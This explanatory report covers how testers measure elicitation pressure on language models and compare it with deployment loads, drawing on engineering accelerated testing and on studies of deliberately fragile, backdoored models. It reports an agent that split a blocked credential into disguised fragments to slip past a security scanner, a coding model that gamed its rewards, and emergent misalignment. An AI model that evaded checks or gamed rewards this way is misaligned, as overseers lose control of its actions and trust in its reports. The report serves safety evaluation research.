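# Comparing artificial elicitation pressure on AI models with the pressures of later training and real deployment

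## What is elicitation pressure, and what does a deployed model face?

Elicitation pressure is anything a tester deliberately does to an AI model to bring out a behaviour, usually an unsafe one, that the model rarely or never shows in ordinary use. The tester might retrain the model on bad examples, alter its internal state while it runs, or fill its prompt with misconduct to imitate. A model that stays safe under strong pressure looks better than one that becomes unsafe under weak pressure, but the comparison means little unless we also know how much pressure the model will face after testing, when its developer trains it further and other people adapt and use it.

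### From training to release

This report covers large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Later training teaches it to behave like an assistant.

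Much of that later training uses two methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and on-policy reinforcement learning. In SFT, the developer supplies example inputs with the outputs it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such outputs more probable. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a scoring rule rates it, and training raises or lowers the probability of similar outputs. The developer doesn't need to supply example answers. "On-policy" means that the outputs come from the current version of the model rather than an older version or another source.

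After a model's release, anyone who holds its weights or can rent access to them can still fine-tune it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) greatly reduces the computing resources required, because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

Before releasing a model, developers test it for traits such as deception, power seeking and willingness to carry out dangerous requests. Kaplan (2026) calls a model's stable tendencies of this kind its disposition in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Developers usually test by grading the model's replies to a set of prompts, but no set can cover every possible input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst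 reply a tester finds may therefore be much milder than the worst the model can give.

Their remedy comes from safety engineering, which tests critical systems under stresses at least as great as those expected in use. For a language model, the extra stress comes from tampering with its weights or internal activations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes such a study. The company, which sells tools for customising models, fine-tuned its Inkling models to elicit their worst capabilities when it was deciding whether to release the weights. The engineering analogy requires that the test stress and the expected stress both be known in the same unit, as they are when an engineer loads a beam to three times its intended load and knows both figures in kilograms.

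### How testers push, and what they measure

Testers who apply pressure by fine-tuning measure it in steps. Each step is one adjustment of the model's weights, computed from one batch of examples. *GradShield* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune without losing safety, tracked three open models during training on 100 examples from a harmful data set and a dialogue-summary data set. At the start, the models nearly always opened their replies to harmful prompts with "I", as in "I cannot". This pattern disappeared within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and after 20 to 25 steps in Llama-2-7B. The first word of a reply is a crude sign of refusal, but the study gives a number of steps for each model, which is the kind of result that matters here.

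An elicitation distance is the smallest elicitation pressure at which an unsafe behaviour passes a stated rate. In practice, it is the smallest pressure anyone has found so far, so a more skilled tester can lower it but not raise it. *TamperBench* (2026) relays an observation that research on tamper-resistant models often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile fine-tuning steps, while outside red teams find that the most resistant models withstand only several hundred.

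Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow, flawed data. In the best-known case, which Kaplan recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then asserted in reply to unrelated questions that AI should enslave humanity. The effect depends on the amount of training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models became misaligned after 40 steps on insecure code, while models whose training stopped at step 8 had learned the task and stayed aligned. Researchers have produced the effect across model families and sizes, even with the smallest LoRA adapters, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but they still dispute why training on such narrow data changes behaviour so broadly.

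Activation steering leaves the weights alone. The tester adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text, and the effect ends when the tester stops. The tester also sets the strength, but activations vary so much in size between layers and between models that one fixed strength can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's own size:

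$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, v$$

Here *h* is the activation, ‖*h*‖ its length, *v* a direction of length one, and α the strength, which the experiments varied from 0 to 1.

In-context examples, or shots, are worked examples placed in the prompt. They too change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompts with zero to 16 shots. The first few shots often brought most of the gain for broadly defined behaviours, while extra shots helped less, and sometimes hurt, for narrowly specified ones.

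Drift is the change in a model's behaviour or internal state that any of these pressures produces. Kaplan induced drift by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The test questions were unrelated to medicine. Some tested whether the model would turn down resources or access beyond what its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, and compared with a version trained only on correct advice, the share of aligned answers fell by about 5 percentage points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 15 points at a half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all were. Plotting the rate of misaligned answers against the harmful share gives a dose-response curve, which shows how the rate of a behaviour changes with the amount of pressure applied.

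Percentage points are often not the best measure of drift. An alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. A rise from 1% to 2% is about 0.7 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% is only 0.04, so log-odds suit rare behaviours, where a doubling matters. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. With reasoning switched on, Kaplan's model dropped 12 points instead of 43 after the fully harmful training, which looks like less than a third of the drift. In log-odds, the two shifts are roughly 1.7 and 2.2.

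KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs has moved from another, without singling out any behaviour. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of output *x* under the changed model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the original, the divergence is the sum over all outputs of *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), which is zero when the two models agree. It doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, a model that a customer has taught to answer in French would have a very large divergence from the original but might be no less safe.

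### Four deployment loads

A deployment load is a pressure that reaches the model after testing, through later training, customers' changes, long contexts or its users. A model can misbehave under such a load even if no one intends harm and the model isn't deceptive. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that models will meet various shifts in conditions over their life-cycle and can misbehave simply because their training generalised badly. The loads differ a good deal in who controls them.

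The developer controls later reinforcement learning. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of evaluations and deploys the new version, as often as every five hours. The rewards have also taught Composer unwanted behavior. The team at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to another program, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The team now penalizes such commands. Outsiders may not know when a model changes in this way because, as Kaplan observes, providers update their models without renaming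 them.

Customers already fine-tune models routinely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers working with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates fine-tuned an open model on specialised financial data, using Thinking Machines' platform. A company that hosts its own models can stop customers from fine-tuning them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models for its current customers; *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that the tuned versions have hundreds of users and handle trillions of tokens. A developer that publishes a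 model's weights can no longer stop others from fine-tuning it, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes growing demand for such models among companies that want cheaper AI they can customise.

Long conversations and agentic contexts, in which a model acts through software tools over many steps, put pressure on a model without changing its weights. The developer sets limits and monitors the model, while the business or person who starts a task decides how long it runs and what it can reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. A security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, and the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when it used the credential. OpenAI's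 pre-deployment evaluations had not caught this kind of failure. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and restored limited use under closer monitoring.

Nobody fully controls the pressure that unusual users put on a deployed model. A provider can filter messages and close accounts, but it does not choose what people write. For example, a user might come to treat an assistant as an oracle, write to it in a private code and ask it to confirm instructions received in dreams. No test suite is likely to contain that exchange. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the more general point that misaligned behaviour may arise only on some kinds of input, and that those inputs may never come up in testing.

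### Why a safety case needs both quantities

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes this definition from established safety engineering. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents. Anthropic called its pilot document a risk report because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that Anthropic had achieved a level set in advance. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covers patterns of deployment and use as well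 as the monitoring of training.

Some safety cases rest on the claim that a model is unable to do serious harm, and others on the claim that the controls around it would stop the harm. An argument from dispositions claims that the model could do harm but will not, and it is the argument most exposed to later change. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), where scheming means the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, all such arguments assume that the model's good properties last throughout deployment and that neither developers nor users modify it in a way that undoes them, for instance by fine-tuning. The paper also judges that a safety case cannot yet rest mainly on such arguments. Yet Cursor modifies its model several times a day, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats shifts in risk through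 fine-tuning, surrounding software and context of use as a normal feature of AI systems. A safety case that relies on this assumption therefore needs evidence that the expected changes will not make the model unsafe.

A clean test result does not provide that evidence. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2-3B whose safety scores dropped after a single training update on benign data and were still well below their earlier level after hundreds of updates. The researchers deliberately trained the model to be fragile, so the experiment does not measure how common such models are, but it shows that a model can pass its tests with almost no elicitation distance.

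The argument needs a margin, which is the gap between the elicitation distance and the largest expected deployment load, both measured in the same unit. Suppose model A turns unsafe after 200 fine-tuning steps and model B after 50, but thousands of customers will fine-tune A and nobody will fine-tune B. A job the size of Kaplan's, with 6,000 examples passed through twice, takes 375 steps at 32 examples per step. The margin depends on the worst of the customers' jobs, so A may have none left, even though its elicitation distance is four times B's.

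It may instead have plenty, because the tester chose the data for the 200 steps to do damage, and most customers will train on harmless material. Kaplan's fine-tuning on correct medical advice left the model's answers about resources and access almost unchanged, at least with reasoning switched on. Model B won't be fine-tuned but might spend days at a time on agentic tasks, and nobody can say offhand how many fine-tuning steps a day of that work is equivalent to. The distances and a list of the pressures each model will face are therefore not enough to tell which model is safer. That also takes a conversion, a rule stating how much of one pressure produces the same drift as a given amount of another. Fitting or checking such a rule requires a calibration run, an experiment that applies a known pressure and records the drift.

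A literature search found no published general conversion, and researchers have seldom made the comparisons needed to derive one. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) observes that studies of steering mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and only to a limited extent with fine-tuning. Testers also can't assume that the same harmful material has the same effect in a prompt as in fine-tuning. When Kaplan put 100 of the harmful medical exchanges into the unmodified model's prompt, with reasoning on, its score for turning down extra resources stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples. The score fell 12 points after fine-tuning on 6,000 of the exchanges.

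Che and colleagues come closer to a usable comparison. They used fine-tuning and prompting to attack 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the knowledge as the best prompt attack. For prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept hidden from the rest of the team, the figure was 60. An evaluator could reasonably use fine-tuning as a cautious guide to what clever prompts might extract from models like these. However, the study doesn't establish how much fine-tuning is equivalent to a given amount of prompting. It also tested what models know, and pressure may affect that quite differently from what they are disposed to do.

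## When can one kind of pressure stand in for another?

Suppose a tester measures how often a model misbehaves after *x* harmful fine-tuning steps and, separately, after a conversation of *y* turns. The results give two dose-response curves, *f*(*x*) for the fine-tuning and *g*(*y*) for the conversation. A dose *x* and a load *y* match when they produce the same rate of misbehaviour:

$$f(x) = g(y), \quad \text{so} \quad y = g^{-1}(f(x))$$

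Here *g*⁻¹ means reading the second curve backwards, from a rate to the load that produces it. If 20 steps and 300 turns each bring the rate to 5%, then 20 steps match 300 turns. The tester has to use the same starting model, prompts and grader both times, because otherwise the match could come from a difference between the tests.

Evaluators would like to infer from the match that if the model turns unsafe at 20 steps, it will stay safe in any conversation shorter than 300 turns. They would also like to apply this rule to behaviours and model versions they haven't tested in long conversations. One pair of equal rates isn't enough evidence for either inference.

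### What makes a match useful for prediction

Both curves have to rise steadily over the range the evaluator uses. If a curve rises and then falls, one rate corresponds to two doses. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* reports such a curve for a deliberately fragile Llama model, which was updated on harmless instructions and then given the 500 harmful requests in AdvBench. The model replied unsafely to 91% of the requests after one update, 96% after ten and 66% after 100. The rate falls back through 91% somewhere between 20 and 50 updates, so a load that produced 91% would match both that dose and a single update. Flat stretches cause a similar problem. If a model never misbehaves in any conversation the evaluator tries, every length of conversation matches zero fine-tuning steps, and the evaluator can't tell how close the longest one came to producing misbehavior.

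The match also has to hold for several behaviours. In the invented example below, both pressures increase two bad behaviours, but in different proportions.

| Behaviour | Rise per 10 fine-tuning steps | Rise per 10 turns of conversation | Steps that match a 50-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's false claim | 1 point | 2 points | 100 |
| Complying with a harmful request | 5 points | 0.2 points | 2 |

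A tester who fitted the conversion on agreement with false claims would equate a 50-turn conversation with 100 steps and expect it to raise harmful compliance by 50 points, but it raises it by 1 point. A tester who fitted the conversion on harmful compliance would expect the same conversation to raise agreement with false claims by 0.2 points, but it raises it by 10. Each conversion is correct for the behaviour it was fitted on. The tester could use a separate conversion for each behaviour, but would then have no way to predict a behaviour that nobody has measured under both pressures.

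Real measurements can disagree about as badly. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* reports an experiment that varied the share of bad medical advice in a model's fine-tuning data. At a 5% share, the model's activations moved 28% as far from those of a model trained on good advice as they did at a 100% share. At 10%, they moved 45% as far. But automated judges flagged a meaningful share of the models' answers to open-ended questions as misaligned only when all the advice was bad. A pressure that matched the 10% model would therefore seem nearly half as strong as training on all bad advice if measured by activations, but would seem to have almost no effect if measured by the judges' ratings.

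A third requirement is that the result shouldn't depend on the order in which the pressure is applied or how it is divided up. A customer might fine-tune a model in three short jobs and then use it in long conversations. If one job matches 10 steps, three jobs should match 30, whatever their order. The fragile Llama allows a rough check because the researchers also varied the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Ten updates at a step size of 0.0001 should do about as much as one at 0.001. On AdvBench, the results were close, with 2.7% and 3.1% of replies safe, but nearly all replies were unsafe by then, so almost any two amounts of training would have given similar results. On Aegis2.0, another safety test, the figures were further apart, at 50.5% and 61.0%. Even a count of fine-tuning steps is therefore ambiguous unless the tester also states the step size, the data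 and whether the training used LoRA or changed all the weights.

Finally, the conversion rule has to carry over to the next version of the model. It is of little use if evaluators must refit it after every update, especially for a product that changes as often as Cursor's. Evaluators can test this by fitting the rule on one version, predicting how much the next will drift under a known load, and then applying that load to see whether the prediction holds.

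### How engineers do it

Engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades. The builders of a communications satellite may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years (Escobar and Meeker, 2006, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*). Accelerated life testing makes parts fail sooner by working them harder, most simply by using them more often. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months, provided the heavier schedule doesn't change the number of loads a bearing survives.

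Testers need failures because most of the information in a test comes from them. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. A safety evaluator who finds two bad replies among thousands has much the same problem as the tester with 2 failures in 1,000.

The handbook speaks of true acceleration when high stress produces the same failures as normal use, only faster. The time to failure in use is then the time to failure under test multiplied by a constant, the acceleration factor (AF). For failures that heat speeds up, engineers often calculate it from the Arrhenius equation, which originally described the speed of chemical reactions:

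$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{stress}}}\right)\right]$$

The activation energy *E*ₐ, in electronvolts (eV), measures how strongly the failure process responds to temperature. Boltzmann's constant *k* is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. For example, an electronic part with an activation energy of 0.7 eV might run at 55 °C (328.15 K) in use and at 125 °C (398.15 K) under test. Then *E*ₐ/*k* is about 8,123, the difference in the inner brackets is about 0.000536, and their product is about 4.35. The exponential of 4.35 is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the test oven are equivalent to roughly 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

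The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. With 0.5 eV in place of 0.7, the factor drops to 22 and the same test covers two and a half years. With 1.0 eV, the factor is about 500 and the test covers 57 years. NIST puts the typical range at roughly 0.3 to 1.5 eV, depending on the materials and how they fail. An engineer who changes the material can't assume the old value still applies, just as an evaluator can't assume a conversion still holds for a new model version.

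Engineers can partly check whether higher stress only makes the same failures happen sooner. If it does, the failure times at different stress levels should form roughly parallel lines on a suitable plot. Meeker (2016) notes in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* that a change in slope often means a different kind of failure has appeared. Evaluators could use the same check. If fine-tuning were simply a faster version of some deployment load, then *f*(*x*) would equal *g*(*cx*) for some constant *c*, and plotting both curves against the logarithm of the dose would show the same shape shifted sideways. Curves of different shapes can still be matched point by point, but the conversion factor then changes with the dose, and the evaluator has little basis for extending it beyond the doses measured.

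Evaluators are also attempting something harder than the Arrhenius calculation, which converts between two amounts of the same stress. Using steering to predict the effects of fine-tuning is more like heating a part to find out how it will stand up to vibration. The closest equivalent to an oven test would be to fine-tune a model on wholly harmful data to predict what a small share of harmful data would do. Engineers also often have a physical theory of the failure to justify the extrapolation. When they don't, they fit a curve to past results, and Escobar and Meeker warn that such a curve can fit the available data very well and still give nonsense outside their range. They accept that long experience with a particular stress and kind of failure can replace theory. Evaluators of language models so far have little theory or experience of this kind.

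### When stress causes a different failure

An acceleration factor applies to one kind of failure, so it is misleading when the stress causes a different kind. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, degrade differently at different temperatures. Metallic lithium tends to build up on an electrode in the cold, while heat speeds the growth of a film there. A hot test could therefore estimate the battery's life well for a warm climate but poorly for a cold one.

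The mistakes can be expensive. According to Meeker, General Electric tested a new refrigerator compressor under accelerated conditions in the 1980s and stopped after a year without failures. More than a million were in service by 1987. The first failed after a year and a half, and nearly all would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million. AT&T predicted from accelerated tests that a new battery would last 70 years, and installed hundreds of thousands in the 1970s. Problems started in 1978. Tests can also produce faults that would never occur in use. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which engineers spent heavily to remove one that appeared only under extreme stress.

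Specialists still disagree about how far to trust such extrapolations. Energiforsk's *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (2026) consulted experts on the ageing of plastics and rubbers in nuclear power plants and found no broadly agreed test method. It advises considering a limit on the test temperature and choosing the acceleration factor according to the consequences of failure. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with several plausible conversions should use the most pessimistic one when the behaviour could do serious harm.

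In a language model, the counterpart of a physical failure mechanism is the change inside the model that leads to the bad output. Testers usually see only the output, and different changes can produce the same one. For example, a model that explains how to build a weapon may have lost its tendency to refuse and be otherwise unchanged. Fine-tuning may instead have caused emergent misalignment, in which case the model might also lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Or the pressure may have damaged the model so badly that its replies are half nonsense, and the grader has marked the nonsense as harmful.

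Damage to a model can make its harmfulness scores misleading. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* used an ordinary Mistral-7B model as a control. At the largest step size, 0.001, a single harmless update made the model break down in what the paper calls a degenerate way. An automated judge scored the harmfulness of its replies to AdvBench from 1 to 5. The average was 1.6 before the update. It fell to 1.2 after an update on one set of general instructions and rose to 4.2 after an update on another. From the scores alone, a tester would conclude that the first update had made the model safer and the second had made it dangerous, but the model may have been broken both times.

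A tester should therefore compare the whole pattern of behaviour under the two pressures before treating a match as meaningful. If fine-tuning makes a model compliant and dishonest, while long conversations make it compliant but leave it honest, the failures are probably different even if the compliance rates match. The tester could also apply a remedy, such as a few steps of safety training, and see whether it fixes the model in both cases.

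### Two models with the same answers

Any conversion from prompting to fine-tuning assumes that a model's answers reveal something about how it will respond to further training. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail, because two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still behave differently after a single training step (one gradient update).

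Two versions of a model can give identical outputs but respond very differently to the same training step, as a model with only two weights shows. Let its output be *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is the input. The output equals the input both when *a* = *b* = 1 and when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, so outputs alone can't distinguish the two versions. Now train each version for one step on a single example with input 1 and correct output 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. Each weight falls by 0.01 times the error, which is 1, times the other weight. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99, and the output for an input of 1 falls to about 0.98. In the second, *b* falls from 0.1 to 0, and so does the output. The same training step therefore changes the second version's output about fifty times as much as the first's.

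The theorem extends this idea to larger networks. It starts with any set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs and any set of update data, harmful or harmless. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers, and robustly aligned if it also gives none after one update on that data, whatever the step size. The researchers prove that static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no test confined to inputs and outputs can certify the robust kind, even with unlimited questions. The proof writes the network's last layer as the product of two matrices, *W*₂*W*₁, and inserts an invertible matrix *A* and its inverse between them:

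$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)$$

The product stays the same, so every output does too, but the gradients change. With a suitable *A*, one update makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question. A second theorem shows that a layer with *h* hidden units can hold up to *h* − 1 forbidden answers, all of which appear after the same update.

The proof approximates a robustly aligned network with a simpler one, then applies a single step of plain gradient descent on squared error to the last two linear layers, with everything before them frozen. The researchers expect the argument to extend to other smooth loss functions. The model must make some error on the update data, since otherwise nothing would change. The forbidden question must not be wholly unrelated to that data, and it must not line up exactly with the data after passing through the first of the two layers. These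 conditions are easy to meet. The choice of *A* also depends on the update data and the step size, which is a more important restriction. So for each planned update there is some model that would fail after it, but the theorem doesn't produce one model that fails after every update.

The proof still rules out a universal conversion from prompting to fine-tuning. Its two models have matching dose-response curves for every form of pressure that works through the prompt, including in-context examples and long conversations, but different curves for fine-tuning. Steering wouldn't distinguish them either, unless the tester happened to steer between the two altered layers, because the rest of the network is identical. Any conversion from prompts or steering to fine-tuning can therefore only be a regularity among models that developers actually train, and evaluators have to establish it by experiment.

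### The experiments on language models

The proof shows that such models exist but gives no practical way to build a large one, so the researchers trained some directly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well with their current weights and badly after one update on 32 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then applied single updates on those examples, other Alpaca examples, Dolly, a similar instruction set, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Unmodified copies of both models served as controls. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to AdvBench at a step size of 0.0001.

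| Model | Before update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, unmodified | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The effect also extended beyond harmful requests. A fragile Llama trained for the honesty test answered 55% of a set of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6% afterwards. Another version, trained to withhold facts about fictitious authors, revealed none of those facts before the update and all of them afterwards.

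The effect of an update depended heavily on its data. One update on mathematics problems removed little of the fragile Llama's safety, while one of the same step size on everyday instructions removed most of it. With larger steps, mathematics problems also did harm. In another fragile Llama, made for a step size of 0.001, an update on them raised the average harm score on AdvBench from 1.0 to 4.9 out of 5. At 0.00001 the method stopped working, because the models either failed the safety tests from the start or didn't change after the update. A model trained for a step of 0.0001 also failed the safety tests at every larger step tested, up to ten times that size, so an attacker wouldn't need to know a customer's exact settings.

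The paper concludes that larger models can hide more, but its evidence comes from a single model, Llama-3.2-3B, fitted with LoRA adapters of four sizes. The researchers trained each version to produce particular strings of random tokens only after an update, and counted a string as hidden if its probability was at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 after it. The number of strings a version could hide grew roughly in proportion to the size of its adapter. This agrees with the second theorem, but the experiment varied the number of trainable weights within one small model. Nobody has shown the same growth across models of increasing size, and the 3-billion- and 7-billion-weight models in the main experiment failed about equally badly.

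These language models also fall short of the theoretical ideal, because their answers before the update don't exactly match those of the originals. A thorough enough set of questions might expose them. The researchers reply that whoever builds such a model can include any known test in its training. That is a fair answer for public benchmarks, but a weaker one for tests the evaluator keeps secret.

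Fragility can still be detected, but according to the two-page summary of *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. Testing behaviour after an update is often practical. An evaluator who applied the planned update to a copy of the model and repeated the safety tests would catch every successful case in the table. But the mathematics results show that passing the tests after one update doesn't guarantee safety after another. Someone who checked the fragile Llama only with a small update on mathematics problems would have passed it, and a customer who then trained it on everyday instructions would have ended up with a dangerous model.

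### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

An effect this extreme probably does not arise naturally. One of the researchers calls it unlikely in a post about the work, *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, and the controls support this. The unmodified Llama's scores barely changed after any of the four updates in the table. The unmodified Mistral lost as much as 7 points on AdvBench, which is probably more than chance on 500 prompts but far from a collapse.

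There is also a more theoretical reason for doubt. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* considers the worry that models will drift away from alignment because alignment is such a specific state. The paper's reply is that hidden misalignment is also very specific, so some asymmetry would have to explain why models drift towards it. The same reply applies to a hair-trigger model, which has to behave well on every test now and badly after the next update. Ordinary training rewards the good behaviour but does not obviously favour the bad behaviour that follows, whereas the researchers deliberately had to train for it.

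Milder fragility could arise without anyone deliberately causing it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the weights responsible for safety lie in regions of high curvature, where even a small, harmless update can change behaviour a great deal. If so, the same fine-tuning could change some ordinary models much more than others, with no sign of this difference in their answers beforehand.

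Evaluators with access to the weights can look for this directly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures the sharpness of each block of weights in safety-trained models before and after harmless fine-tuning. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the model's gradients on examples of refusal, and it is high when a small change in some combination of weights would strongly affect the refusals. The same calculation gives 2 for the balanced toy model above and about 100 for the lopsided one. Two models with similar sharpness would be better candidates for sharing a conversion than two that only give similar answers.

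Anyone who builds on someone else's model still faces the risk that someone deliberately trained it to misbehave only after a customer fine-tunes it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who study this kind of attack. Developers who trained their model from the start have good reason to discount the risk, but a company that downloads a model should test copies updated with its own data and settings before it relies on a conversion that someone else fitted.

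## How many in-context examples is a unit of steering worth?

The clearest measured conversion between two kinds of pressure links activation steering to in-context examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applied both to the same models at the same time and fitted one formula to the results. Under this formula, a unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behaviour whatever the prompt contains. The number of examples needed to add that amount can range from a handful at the start of a prompt to dozens further on.

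### Where the formula comes from

The formula is an application of Bayes' rule. Take a trait such as narcissism, and suppose the model's answers depend on an internal probability that the assistant in the conversation has the trait. The paper calls this probability the model's belief. Write *c* for having the trait and *c′* for lacking it. After a prompt *x*, the odds of the trait are

$$o = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

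The first ratio gives the odds of the trait before the prompt. The second measures how much more likely the prompt is with the trait than without it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which steering changes one term and examples change the other.

Examples change the second ratio. In the main experiments, every example showed the assistant answering as someone with the trait would. If each one counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. But earlier work on prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples, including a study of "many-shot jailbreaking" by Anil and colleagues, had found diminishing returns that follow a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the *n*-th example contribute *A*/*n*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the returns diminish. (It isn't the steering strength, which is *m* from here on.) Adding up the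 contributions gives approximately

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Steering changes the first ratio. This step assumes that the model represents the trait as a direction *d* in its activations, so that the log-odds equal a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, *w* · *v*, plus a constant. Steering with strength *m* replaces *v* with *v* + *m d*, which adds *m*(*w* · *d*) to the log-odds. Since *w* · *d* is the same number for every prompt, the paper calls it *a* and treats steering as a change in the odds the model starts with. If *b* is the starting log-odds without steering, then

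$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and the probability of an answer that fits the trait is 1/(1 + *e*^(−log *o*)). An earlier equation in the paper has minus signs in front of both terms. It gives the same answer only with the mirror-image S-curve, 1/(1 + *e*^*x*), which one of the appendices uses.

The two answers are equally likely when log *o* is zero. Solving for *N* gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the trait takes over:

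$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

### What one unit of steering replaces

Suppose *a* = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These values are invented so that a unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds and *N* examples add the square root of *N*. A model that starts at *b* = −4 crosses over at 16 examples, or at 4 with one unit of steering. A model that starts at *b* = −8 crosses over at 64 examples, or at 36 with one unit. The unit adds 2 to the log-odds in both models, but it replaces 12 examples in the first and 28 in the second.

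The next table follows the second model as its prompt fills up.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds without steering | Rate without steering | Rate with one unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

The unit of steering raises the rate by about a fifth of a percentage point on an empty prompt, a small enough effect that a tester might dismiss it, but by 38 points on a prompt with 36 examples. This is why the paper warns that behaviour can change suddenly once the context or the steering passes some threshold.

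An evaluator who wants to imitate a long context by steering on an empty prompt can set the two contributions equal, so that *a m* = γ*N*^(1−α). With the invented values, 100 examples match 5 units of steering and 400 examples match 10. The starting log-odds *b* cancels out, so further safety training that only lowered *b* would make the model harder to push without changing the conversion.

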